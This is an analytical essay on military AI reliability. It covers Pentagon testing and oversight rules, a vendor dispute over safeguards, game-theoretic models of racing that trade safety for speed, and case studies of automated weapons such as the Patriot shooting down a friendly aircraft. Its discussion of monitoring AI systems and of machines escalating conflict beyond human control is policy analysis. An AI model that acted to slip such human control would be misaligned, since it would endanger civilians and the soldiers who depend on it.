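In a review published in October 2026, GAO surveyed the officials in charge of 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets and help with tactical decisions. It asked about six "responsible AI" tenets that the Pentagon adopted in 2021, which call for verification and real-time monitoring of systems. Most teams had taken at least first steps to follow them. But four officials said their project's requirements did not match the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would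 continuously monitor the system after deployment.

Six of the ten projects had identified risks in using their system in operations, which may be to their credit, because it suggests they looked for them. Ten projects are too few to represent three hundred, and some were at an early stage. Three officials could not say whether anyone would monitor their system, which is harder to excuse. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets are a memo, not a formal instruction.

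The directive is weakened too, because it relies on a plan that the Pentagon has only partly carried out. Before the three senior officials approve an autonomous weapon that uses AI, they must verify that it is consistent with the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, the Pentagon's plan for putting its principles into practice. In April 2026, 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The division in charge had filled 3 of its 10 posts by February and did not expect to fill the rest. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials said they had been busy with other things, such as guidance on generative AI.

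### A seller that raised the question of reliability

In 2026 the best-known objection to unreliable AI weapons came from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and was selling AI to the Pentagon. On 9 January Hegseth told his department to require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon responded in February and March with measures that included labelling Anthropic a risk to its supply chain. Liang calls the measures unprecedented coercion of a prominent American technology firm.

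Horowitz told Schneider that he thought most of the quarrel was needless. He shared Anthropic's doubts about large language models but objected to the phrase "fully autonomous weapons", because nobody knows what it covers. As far as he knew, the Pentagon was not asking for such a weapon, so the company was worried about a request that might come later. He also pointed out that Anthropic thought autonomous weapons made sense but that its own technology was not good enough for them.

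He gave two reasons why such a weapon was unlikely anyway. First, an autonomous weapon generally has no data link to rely on, so a model that runs only in a distant data centre cannot control it. Second, he doubted that a weapon run by a language model would pass the Pentagon's own review. Everybody agrees that weapons need testing, but it is still difficult to work out how to test a language model for a use in which mistakes kill people.

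If Horowitz is right, the Pentagon's own rules would have given Anthropic what it asked for. But this depends on the rules staying as they are. The directive is a policy that one deputy secretary signed and another can waive, and three months after the dispute the White House ordered a rewrite. A contract clause would have survived the rewrite. A promise to keep to "any lawful use" adds little, because a weapon can be lawful to buy and still work badly. Schneider asked Horowitz how much anyone could rely on the rules under the present leadership. Horowitz replied that a company with that fear has a reason not to deal with the Pentagon at all, and that the fear is not specific to autonomous weapons. That is a good answer to someone who expects the Pentagon to break its rules, but it does not help a seller who expects the Pentagon to obey its rules and also change them.

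The Pentagon's side also has an argument from reliability, because troops cannot depend on a system if its maker can forbid them to use it halfway through a war. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, told a hearing that she did not believe a private company should "get to decide what the rules are". She thought Congress should decide them.

### The June memorandum and the missing update

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, President Trump blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that had slowed AI adoption, and told the military and intelligence agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. He also ordered them to ensure that no company could disable or degrade an AI system on which troops depend, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Crowell & Moring's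 *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, interprets the last order as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. A vendor with Anthropic's doubts now has to weigh them against the risk of losing its government business.

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. That fits the memorandum's tone and most of its deadlines, but it includes more on reliability than the article's title suggests. Agencies must test all the AI they adopt, and it must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Trump defined reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions, and robustness as the ability to keep performing outside the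 conditions for which a system was meant. He also asked for standard testing methods within 120 days and for plans for an AI test range. Officials could cite the memorandum either to delay a weak system or to wave it through.

The memorandum also set the 90-day deadline for updating Directive 3000.09. Few people in Washington defended the old version. Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican, said that the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions faster than the directive was designed to handle. Emil Michael, who as under secretary for research and engineering is one of the officials who approve such weapons before development, agreed that it "absolutely needs updating", Military Times reported. He cited the technology's growing capability, what adversaries might do, and the lessons of the war with Iran. He expected the rules to recognise different levels of risk and to change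 more often.

The 90 days ran out on 3 September, but no updated directive was publicly known in early December. Vincent's account of a 30 November memo setting out milestones for the new Autonomous Warfare Command does not mention one. The Pentagon may have an unreleased draft, and the June memorandum provided for a classified annex. Until a new text appears, the 2023 version remains the published rule. A programme manager who starts work on an autonomous weapon today has to plan several years of tests knowing that the review will change but not how.

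Congress may act first. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would write the existing review and standards for testing into law, so that a defence secretary could no longer abolish the review by memo. The bill would also set up a register of failures and near misses, and make DOT&E responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work against adversaries who adapt. Liang notes that the Pentagon wants to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. The senators also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so they were not trying to hold autonomous weapons back. The House version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon, and Liang thinks it is uncertain whether the Senate's rules will become law.

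### Counting delay as a risk

Besides the interim approvals and the limits on repeated reviews, the counter-drone memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September requires every approval step to have a named owner, a deadline and a route for complaints. ExecutiveGov reports that if an approving official does not answer within 30 days, the person who made the request must notify the defence secretary's office. Hegseth reissued the memo with corrections on 5 November. According to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026), officials must record any delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force that coordinates defences against drones.

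Officials who ignore the risk of delay make bad decisions, because a drone that gets through while a defence system is waiting for paperwork does as much damage as one that gets through because the system failed. But under the memo, an official who refuses to approve a system must sign an explanation and send it to superiors, and one who is slow can expect a call from the secretary's office. The published accounts describe no matching duty to report an approval that turned out badly. An official who doubts a system's test results therefore has a personal reason not to say so.

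Some limits remain. The Pentagon's announcement, carried in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, bases interim approvals on tests that support a finding of low or manageable risk. It adds that the memo does not authorise anyone to break the law or compromise the safety of the public or service members. The promise to cut approval times from months to days or weeks applies only to systems that have already been tested and validated.

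The memo matters more because Directive 3000.09 exempts some systems from the senior review, including jammers and guns that shoot down drones over an occupied base under a person's supervision. The ordinary safety and legal reviews are the main checks on these systems, and Hegseth shortened those reviews.

He also told officials to accept one another's test results. This is sensible for a radio or a gun mount but riskier for a classifier, whose performance can depend heavily on where it is used. A system that learned to tell drones from birds over a Texas base may do worse on an Alaskan coast full of seabirds. Services may still repeat a safety review if a material change creates a new risk, so a repeat review may depend on whether officials count a change of climate or wildlife as material. For weapons that need senior approval, the directive lists a change in operating environment among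 those that can require a new review.

### What the old procedures cost

The people shortening these procedures have a fair complaint. Before September, one service could repeat a safety review that another had already finished on the same counter-drone system for the same use. A commander with a tested system might then wait months for permission to connect it to military networks, and longer for radio frequencies. Meanwhile, unidentified drones were flying over American bases, some apparently in coordinated swarms, and Iran was launching drones at American forces in the Gulf.

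CSIS argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture." Its analysts write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous drones in Ukraine and learning from every engagement, and that the United States cannot match this by deliberating. They recommend that the American military start experimenting now in its own exercises, where it controls the conditions, and study systematically how the systems fail before giving them more freedom. This would add realistic trials and hold them earlier. Project Agincourt, the effort to set up the new command, goes further and counts combat among the tests that will decide which systems to buy in quantity.

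These proposals, often grouped together as "cutting red tape", differ in how much knowledge about a weapon the services would lose. When a service skips a second review of an unchanged system, it loses almost none, and when an official signs in ten days instead of ninety, it may lose none. The V-22 programme skipped 70 tests of a hazard that it had already identified, and lost the knowledge that it needed. Halving the staff of DOT&E does not cancel any particular test, but it makes it less likely that someone with no stake in the programme will notice when a service cancels one.

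The Pentagon can also tighten its rules when it sees a danger. Under instructions that took effect on 8 September, described in MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, developers must treat AI-written code as unverified. It must go through the same or similar review and security testing as human-written code, and a person must approve any AI-generated change that affects safety. The instructions, titled "Accelerated Mission Software", also call AI a "force multiplier" for speed and quality.

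## Fear of falling behind a rival

Hegseth justified putting speed first by saying that military AI would be a race. Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* denies that an arms race exists, but warns that believing in one can weaken testing.

### Rivalry without an arms race

Scharre takes his definition of an arms race from the political scientist Michael Wallace. Wallace wrote in 1979 that an arms race needs two or more states of roughly comparable strength that raise their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, and do so because of each other rather than for domestic reasons. He put normal growth in military budgets at 4% to 5% a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10%, sometimes 20% or 25%.

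Bloomberg Government estimated that the United States spent $5 billion on AI research and development in the 2020 fiscal year, only about 0.7% of a defence budget of more than $700 billion. Scharre says these estimates are crude because AI is a general technology like electricity, and nobody can count it the way they count ships.

The two-hundredfold increase requested for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group looks more like the growth Wallace had in mind. But Task & Purpose's *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight* quotes a Pentagon official who said the $53.6 billion request covers all uncrewed efforts, including purchases, training and maintenance. The group could take up to five years to spend it, which would average about $11 billion a year, or 1% of the regular defence budget. Most of the money would buy equipment and supplies. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon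 Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* lists only $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy", the item closest to AI software.

The same package contains $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Together the two items would bring AI to about 3.5% of the $1.45 trillion request, five times its share in 2020. The comparison with 2020 is rough, because infrastructure is not research and the Pentagon wants the money as a one-time investment.

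Congress may refuse most of it. Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) reported in November that Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said the $350 billion package containing both sums was "not going to happen". Senate appropriators instead offered the autonomy group $3 billion through the ordinary budget, which is still 13 times its previous $225 million. Congress has until 11 December to settle the matter, according to UA.News' *US Senate subcommittee proposes $1.1 trillion for defense in 2027*. Emil Michael has said that if the package fails, the Pentagon would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to keep funding cheap drones.

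Wallace's test uses total military spending, and by that measure the United States is closer to an arms race than it was when Scharre wrote. If Congress approved everything proposed, the budget would roughly double between 2020 and 2027, growing about 10% a year before inflation, or 6% to 7% without the extra package. After inflation, the average increase would be below Wallace's threshold, though the increase in a single year could exceed it.

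Wallace also requires that rivalry cause the growth. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as reasons to spend more, but it also describes thin munitions stocks and limited factory capacity as problems. Rogers spoke of the shortfall that fighting in Venezuela and Iran had left in the defence budget, so some of the increase would pay for wars the United States has already fought.

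Scharre's warning does not depend on any of these sums. A programme can drop a test without spending any money, and extra money can pay for more trials. The Army, for example, plans to let developers use its test ranges more often.

### From fear to shorter tests

Scharre thinks that a security dilemma describes military AI better than an arms race does. The scholar Charles Glaser pointed out that lowering an enemy's security need not be bad, because it may make the enemy less willing to attack. But if the enemy responds, both sides may end up with the same balance of power as before and a worse kind of war. With AI, Scharre fears combat too fast for people to control and machines that nobody has properly tested.

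The second danger is a race to the bottom on safety. It starts with a report that another state is close to fielding some system. Officials decide that falling behind would put their country at a serious disadvantage, so they accept a risk they would otherwise have refused, and the other state then reacts the same way. A false report has the same initial effect as a true one.

Soldiers' demand for working weapons ought to interrupt this sequence. Scharre argues that it may not, because people in a hurry misjudge the risk. Armed forces test new equipment because its accident rate, unlike that of mature equipment, is unknown. Nobody in the V-22 programme calculated that the aircraft was worth 30 lives. Pressure can also distort an organisation's view of a danger, which is how sociologists have explained the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. A general who wants a reliable weapon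 may still approve an unreliable one, because the pressure that shortened the tests has also persuaded him that they were sufficient.

This account is plausible, but Scharre has little direct evidence that military rivalry shortens tests. The V-22 programme had no foreign rival, and Germany's fear of French gas explains why it developed a terrible weapon, but not why a country would field a defective one. His examples of competition's effect come from civilian firms, where he suggests the rush to market may have contributed to accidents with self-driving cars and airline autopilots.

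Scharre notes in a footnote that American submariners have extremely low accident rates, which he attributes to strict procedures such as the Navy's SUBSAFE programme. The Soviet and Russian submarine force had a much higher rate. The two navies were rivals in the same oceans for decades, so rivalry alone does not determine how careful a service will be.

Scharre wants governments to invest visibly in testing, because spending convinces rivals more than a declaration does, and to avoid messages that make others hurry. He criticises Will Roper, then in charge of Air Force purchasing, for writing in 2020 that "the only thing worse than fearing AI itself is fearing not having it". The United States had reason to start with its own testing procedures, because in 2019 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, found that the Pentagon's methods were "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and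 safety of AI applications".

### When haste pays: an illustration

An invented example helps show when soldiers' interest in reliability will stop a race. Two armies are developing the same kind of weapon, and each must choose between testing it fully and fielding it early. A fully tested weapon fails 5% of the time and an early one fails 25% of the time. If one army fields first, it gains an advantage worth *g* and the other loses the same amount. If they field at the same time, neither gains. When a weapon fails, its owner loses *c*.

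An army that fields early raises its expected loss from failures from 0.05*c* to 0.25*c*. It gains *g* if the other army is still testing, and avoids losing *g* if the other army has also fielded early. Fielding early is therefore the better choice whenever *g* is greater than 0.2*c*. The table shows the results for both armies when *g* is 3.

| What the armies do | A failure costs 10 | A failure costs 20 |
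|---|---|---|
| Both test | −0.5 each | −1 each |
| One fields early, the other tests | +0.5 for the early army, −3.5 for the other | −2 for the early army, −4 for the other |
| Both field early | −2.5 each | −5 each |

If a failure loses an army 10 points, each army does better by fielding early, whatever the other does. Both therefore field early, and each ends up 2 points worse off than if both had tested. If a failure loses an army 20 points, an army does worse by fielding early even if its rival is still testing, so both test. In both cases, each army wants a weapon that works and bears the full loss if its own weapon fails. The need for reliability therefore prevents haste only when the loss from failure is large enough compared with the advantage of being first.

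Some early fielding is sensible. When a cheap drone misses, its owner may lose little more than the price of the drone, so an army could reasonably field it half-tested even if it had no rival. But an early-warning system that falsely reports a nuclear attack could cause a catastrophe.

The threshold for fielding early also falls when tests are poor, because waiting for them prevents fewer failures. Suppose that trials at home reproduce battle so poorly that they cut failures only from 25% to 15%. Fielding early is then better whenever *g* is greater than 0.1*c*, so the armies field early even when *c* is 20.

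The need for reliability can also discourage haste by reducing the gain from being first. If an army gains from being first only when its weapon works, an early weapon that fails a quarter of the time brings only three-quarters of the advantage. Haste is then worthwhile only when *g* is greater than about 0.27*c*.

In this example, each army's best choice is the same whatever it believes about the other. Scharre's argument needs beliefs to matter, and they do once falling behind hurts more than getting ahead helps. Suppose that being first is worth only 1, being second is worth −3, and a failure is worth −10. An army that expects its rival to test should test too, since fielding early would lower its result from −0.5 to −1.5. An army that expects its rival to field early should do the same, since testing would lower its result from −2.5 to −3.5. With these numbers, an army should field early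 if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do so.

Suppose one army receives a false report that the other is rushing, and fields early in response. Its rival had been testing, but the best reply to an army that has fielded early is to do the same. The false report has then come true, and both armies end with a payoff of −2.5, although each would have preferred to keep testing.

These armies could avoid a rush by reassuring each other, because neither wants to field early if the other waits. Reassurance would not help the armies in the table when the loss from a failure is 10, since each would field early even if it were certain that its rival was still testing. They would need an enforceable agreement. The measures that Scharre recommends, such as openness about testing and less talk of races, therefore suit a rivalry driven by fear better than one driven by the hope of gain.

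### A race that only one team can win

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a more elaborate version of this problem, in which teams race to build the first very powerful AI. They say the model also applies to other races in which the first to finish gains a large advantage.

Each team gets a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise ends in disaster. A successful winner receives 1, and a disaster leaves every team with 0. A team that loses to a successful rival receives 1 minus its "enmity", so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

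The model's Nash equilibrium is a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability. A team that slightly lowers its safety is more likely to win, and the gain is larger when capability varies little between teams, because a small rise in score then moves the team past more rivals. But the team also runs more risk in the races it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when safety equals the range of capability divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams.

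In this model, two bitter rivals whose capability varies between 0 and 1 choose a safety level of 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster. If capability varies between 0 and 2, skill matters more than haste and both rivals choose complete safety. With five teams instead of two, the safety level drops to 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%.

In the model, disaster becomes more likely as rivals learn more about capability. The two bitter rivals with the wider range of capability run no risk when neither knows its own capability or the other's. If each learns its own, the chance of disaster is one in three, because a team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions. If each also learns the other's, the chance rises to five in twelve, because a leader who can see a rival close behind gives up safety to stay ahead.

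Armstrong and colleagues therefore do let the winner suffer from its own failure, and the race to the bottom happens anyway. But their disaster also ruins everybody else, whereas a drone that crashes or attacks the wrong vehicle hurts its owner and may benefit the enemy. They do not consider that case, but a small change to their model covers it. Suppose that a failure leaves the rival as well off as if it had won. For the two bitter rivals with the narrow range of capability, the safety level then rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and the chance of failure falls from 50% to 25%. Each has less reason to hurry because a reckless opponent may defeat himself. Horowitz's argument is therefore stronger for ordinary weapons than for the technology in the original model, though a 25% chance of failure is still high.

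The result depends most on how much a team can gain by skimping on safety. In the model, each point of safety a team gives up adds a point of speed, and the team with the highest score always wins. If capability varies little, every team abandons all precautions, but if it varies a lot, skimping on safety gains little and the danger shrinks.

### States that can wait

Armies can also postpone a decision and learn more, which the first model does not allow. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022, preliminary draft) models two states that choose in each period whether to use a new technology or wait. Their knowledge grows randomly over time. A state can use the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker version it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the contest but also to cause a disaster. A state with full knowledge runs no risk of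 disaster.

The published summary of *Safety Not Guaranteed* reports that whether the danger is greatest when two states are level depends on hostility and on how far behind the weaker state is. A weaker state that is only moderately hostile, or has little chance of winning, waits until it catches up. A very hostile one with a fair chance of winning gambles on technology it does not yet understand. The danger falls if it catches up, because it can then get the same performance more safely. Russia or China might therefore be most tempted to field untested AI when it is some way behind but still thinks it can win, and the United States might hurry in response.

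Safety research can also make disaster more likely. In one of the paper's examples, hostility between two states is low, and the most powerful version of a technology causes a disaster about 21% of the time that a state uses it. Both states hold back from using it. When engineers reduce the risk to 16%, both states use it at every stage, and the overall chance of disaster rises. Horowitz expects armed forces to field AI when it becomes good enough, as these states do, but a state in a race may count a 16% chance of disaster as good enough. Once a technology is safe enough that both states would use it anyway, further improvements reduce the danger.

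In the main version of the model, a disaster harms both states, as an accidental nuclear war would. Stafford and colleagues also tried a version in which a failure mainly harms the state that used the technology. They mention the Second World War, when the American armed forces moved rapidly from biplanes to jets and more than 15,000 people died in aviation accidents on American soil. In this version, a state has one less reason to hurry, because it no longer needs to win quickly to prevent its rival from causing a disaster for both. The two main results still hold, because a state still loses when its rival wins. That is enough to make both take risks that leave them worse off than if they could have promised each other to be careful.

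Of these models, this version most directly challenges the idea that armed forces will be careful because they suffer from their own failures. But its support comes from numerical examples, and it assumes a contest that one state can win outright. Greater hostility also never reduces the danger in the model, so it gives no reason to expect trouble between friends. If Britain were about to field a better drone, the United States would probably not cut its own tests in response.

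### What each side knows

Neither of these models leaves much room for both luck and secrecy. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (2023; later version in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2024), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager kept the first model's trade of safety for speed but allowed the weaker side to win sometimes. They call the strength of the link between performance and victory "decisiveness". When decisiveness is low, a state with a small lead wins only slightly more often than its rival. In their formula, a lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning at a decisiveness of 1 and an 88% chance at 20.

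More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then brings a large increase in the chance of winning. States that learn they are far apart in strength cut fewer corners, since the laggard can't catch up that way and the leader doesn't need to, but states that learn they are close cut their precautions sharply. Open knowledge of each other's strength is therefore safer than secrecy when decisiveness is low and more dangerous when it is high. In the model's main example, the change comes at a decisiveness of about 6.

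Here too, a disaster hurts everyone, including the state that causes it. When the model allows disasters to come from the loser's tests as well as the winner's, both states take less care, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. Safety rises as disasters become more harmful. Horowitz relies on this effect, and it is why the armies in the illustration test when a failure means a loss of 20.

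All of these models assume that the race has a finish line and that the first to cross it gains an enormous advantage. That assumption fits ordinary weapons badly. Emery-Xu and colleagues themselves expect little corner-cutting over a new fighter or tank, even between bitter enemies, because a state that comes second is only slightly worse off. The same should be true of most AI-enabled drones. An army that fields one six months early may have an advantage only for those six months, before the enemy copies it or learns to jam it.

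Decisions depend, however, on what leaders believe they would lose by falling behind. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. A leader who thinks a targeting program is that important will accept a failure rate in it that he would never accept in a tank. Talk of a decisive race can therefore make officials value being first more, even if nothing has changed on the battlefield. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly warn that unfounded hype about rapid progress may raise the danger.

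### How careful are the rivals?

American officials who fear a race usually assume that the other side will test less. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the American government, wrote in a report that Scharre quotes that Russia and China were likely to field AI systems that had been tested less rigorously than comparable American ones and might be unsafe or unreliable. Scharre agrees that both countries care less than the United States about ethics, safety and international law.

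The commission's forecast compared Chinese and American testing, so it could prove wrong if China tests more than expected or if the United States tests less, and the Pentagon has since halved the staff of its independent test office. Less concern for ethics is also weak evidence of poor testing. A commander who doesn't care about bystanders has a reason to skip trials that would reveal a danger to civilians, but he still wants his drones to hit enemy tanks, so he has no such reason to skip trials of whether they can find a tank under camouflage netting.

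Scharre's evidence about China comes mainly from writers who expected combat to become too fast for human decisions. One of them, Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College, wrote in 2016 that AI would disruptively change the rules of the game. Officers who expect faster combat have a reason to automate early, but they may also want machines that fail less often for the same reason. Chen's prediction does not show that China would accept unreliable ones.

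The American belief that China is reckless could do harm even if China were careful. In a model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, an autocracy that minds disasters less than a democracy does takes fewer precautions. The democracy then cuts its own precautions below the level it would choose against another democracy, based on what it knows about the kind of government it faces. An American official who overestimates Chinese recklessness would therefore lower American standards.

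States have overestimated a rival's lead before. In the late 1950s the US Air Force thought that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and might have hundreds by 1959. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 such missiles to its own 40, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, and by 1965 it had built more than 1,000. Khrushchev had been bluffing, and his own programme moved more slowly because he knew the United States was ahead.

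The missile race is good evidence that a false belief can speed up a weapons programme, but weaker evidence about testing, because the figures count missiles built, not tests skipped. The first satellites are a more relevant example. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower gave new priority to an American project that had been repeatedly delayed. An American launch failed that December, and the country's first satellite reached orbit in January 1958. This time the Soviet Union really was ahead, as feared, but nothing in the account shows that haste caused the failed launch.

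The atomic bomb is a clear case of a government accepting a risk because of a rival. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues showed that this was very unlikely, but some doubt remained when the United States went ahead with the first test in 1945. Fear of a German bomb had driven the project from the start. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one.

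But Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear planner, notes that the leaders of the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose. They did not slow down, even though the rival was no longer a reason to hurry.

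## The pace of combat

The pace of combat puts pressure on the soldiers who use a weapon, just as rivalry between states puts pressure on the officials who decide when to field it. A fast pace can also change which weapon soldiers should regard as reliable, because a good decision is useless if it comes after an incoming missile has landed.

### Seconds to decide

If a ship's radar picks up a missile 25 km away, the missile arrives in about 83 seconds at 300 metres a second, slightly slower than sound, and in 25 seconds at 1,000 metres a second. In that time the crew must notice it, decide that it is hostile, choose a weapon and fire, and the shot must reach it. A gun that can hit a missile only in the last 1.5 km of its flight has five seconds to do so against the slower missile and one and a half against the faster one.

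Now suppose that four missiles arrive together. In this invented example, a trained operator needs 20 seconds for each and stops it 95% of the time, while a machine needs two seconds and stops it 80% of the time. Against the slower missiles, the operator has time for all four and stops 3.8 on average, while the machine stops 3.2, so the captain should leave the job to the operator. Against the faster missiles, the operator has time for only one, while the machine still stops 3.2. The operator is as skilled as before, but reliability depends on the conditions of use, including the time available.

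Naval crews deal with this problem by switching guns such as the Phalanx to automatic when too many missiles are coming in. The operator's main decision is whether to make the switch, which depends largely on what else is in the air nearby.

Several limits keep this delegation small. The gun defends the ship that carries it and does not search for targets. ARI, an American group that campaigns for AI regulation, points out that such weapons also run on fixed if-then rules rather than learned ones. But Scharre told the podcast 80,000 Hours that armed forces have not widely used the automated modes of air and missile defences in conflicts. So these systems' decades in service are weaker evidence of safety than they seem.

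People also make mistakes when time is short, even when the machine gives them correct information. In July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking fighter might. The crew fired about four minutes after the aircraft appeared on their radar.

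*Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software in military accidents, traces part of the error to the design of the display, which showed altitude but not whether it was rising or falling. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had served on ships with earlier versions of the system, had argued unsuccessfully for such an indicator in the 1970s. Without it, operators had to subtract readings taken at different times themselves during combat. So keeping a person in charge does not guarantee a sound decision when there are only minutes to make it.

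### Faster but worse

In missile defence, the attacker's speed determines how quickly defenders must respond. In a speech in May 2016, Robert Work, then the deputy defence secretary, raised the broader question of how the United States should respond if its rivals turned to "Terminators" that made decisions faster, "even if they're bad".

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre describes the pace of combat as a classic security dilemma. When one state automates, its rivals have less time to react, so they automate too. All of them end up fighting faster and with less human control, perhaps with no advantage to anyone. He compares this to predators and prey evolving in response to each other. It could happen even if every state tested its machines thoroughly, so it differs from a race to the bottom on safety.

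Whether a fast, unreliable weapon beats a slower, more reliable one depends on the kind of mistakes it makes. Suppose a robot gun fires once a second and hits half the time, while a gun with a human operator takes three seconds to fire a shot that hits nine times in ten. The robot has a three in four chance of winning with the two shots it fires before the operator's first. Speed can make up for poor aim, but not for poor identification. A robot that mistakes friendly vehicles for enemy ones will only destroy them sooner, and one that shoots at decoys will run out of ammunition sooner. The best reply to Work, that fast wrong decisions can lose battles, therefore holds only for some kinds of wrong decision.

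Scharre's main comparison comes from finance. Trading firms use programs that buy and sell within milliseconds, which have contributed to "flash crashes", in which prices move violently before anyone can intervene. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which temporarily halt trading when a price moves too quickly. No one can impose a similar halt on two armies, so Scharre worries about a "flash war", in which machines react to each other and escalate the fighting before leaders can control it.

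This comparison is a problem for the argument that armed forces will be careful because they suffer from their own failures. Trading firms lose their own money when their programs fail, yet flash crashes happened anyway. Each program may work well when its owner tests it alone and cause trouble only when many programs react to one another. Armies face the same difficulty because they don't know how their machines will interact with the enemy's until they fight.

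The comparison with automated trading is imperfect, because programs can trade thousands of times while a drone is still flying to its target. Weapons also have to be in range, and crews have to reload them, which gives commanders some time to intervene. A flash war is most plausible where the two sides' weapons are already close together, or where the attack is electronic.

Leaders' wish to keep control, on which Horowitz relies, has the opposite effect. Scharre says senior American officers strongly believe people should stay involved in decisions to use force, although official policy does not require it in those terms. He thinks this belief comes from healthy scepticism about AI. But he also says that what works on the battlefield will ultimately decide how armed forces change, so the officers' preference may not survive a war in which slower forces lose.

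The case for control is strongest in decisions about escalation. In the Soviet false alarm of 1983, the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to judge the alarm. He knew that the system was new, thought that a real attack would involve far more than the five missiles on his screen, and called the radar stations, which had detected nothing. He reported a malfunction, although he later said he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even. A machine that answered the alarm faster would not have helped, though Petrov did have a separate set of sensors to check against.

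### How the Patriot shot down friendly aircraft

American crews operating the Patriot air-defence system in Iraq in 2003 had less time than Petrov and less to check against. In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017) explains how the Army came to rely on the automatic mode. John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years.

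Engineers adapted the Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, commanders would have accepted a high risk of mistakes. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there may be many friendly aircraft. Early studies by Hawley and others suggested that the automatic mode's rules were too brittle for this, meaning they could not handle ambiguous cases. When the Army fielded the Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

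This policy changed in the Gulf War of 1991, when Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles came too fast for operators in semi-automatic mode and crews switched to automatic. The Army was very pleased with the results. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about the risks of such automation, but he failed to persuade the people who developed the system and its training. The Army then used less experienced crews and gave them less training.

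In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, flying straight at the battery. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and their missile killed both airmen, striking the Tornado at a range of 25 km, according to the trade magazine FlightGlobal.

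The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes several things that went wrong together:

- The computer's criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have, so a descending Tornado met them.
- The aircraft's "identification friend or foe" equipment, which answers a radio challenge with a code, had failed, probably because of a power fault that the cockpit did not display.
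- The battery had not loaded a second set of codes that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which may have been the reason.
- Without that equipment, the crew also had a poorer picture of the airspace around them.
- Training had taught the crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms.

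The inquiry also found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The crew had only a minute because the computer had misclassified the plane as a missile, so the need for speed was a weaker reason to trust the computer than it seemed to them. The American investigation concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

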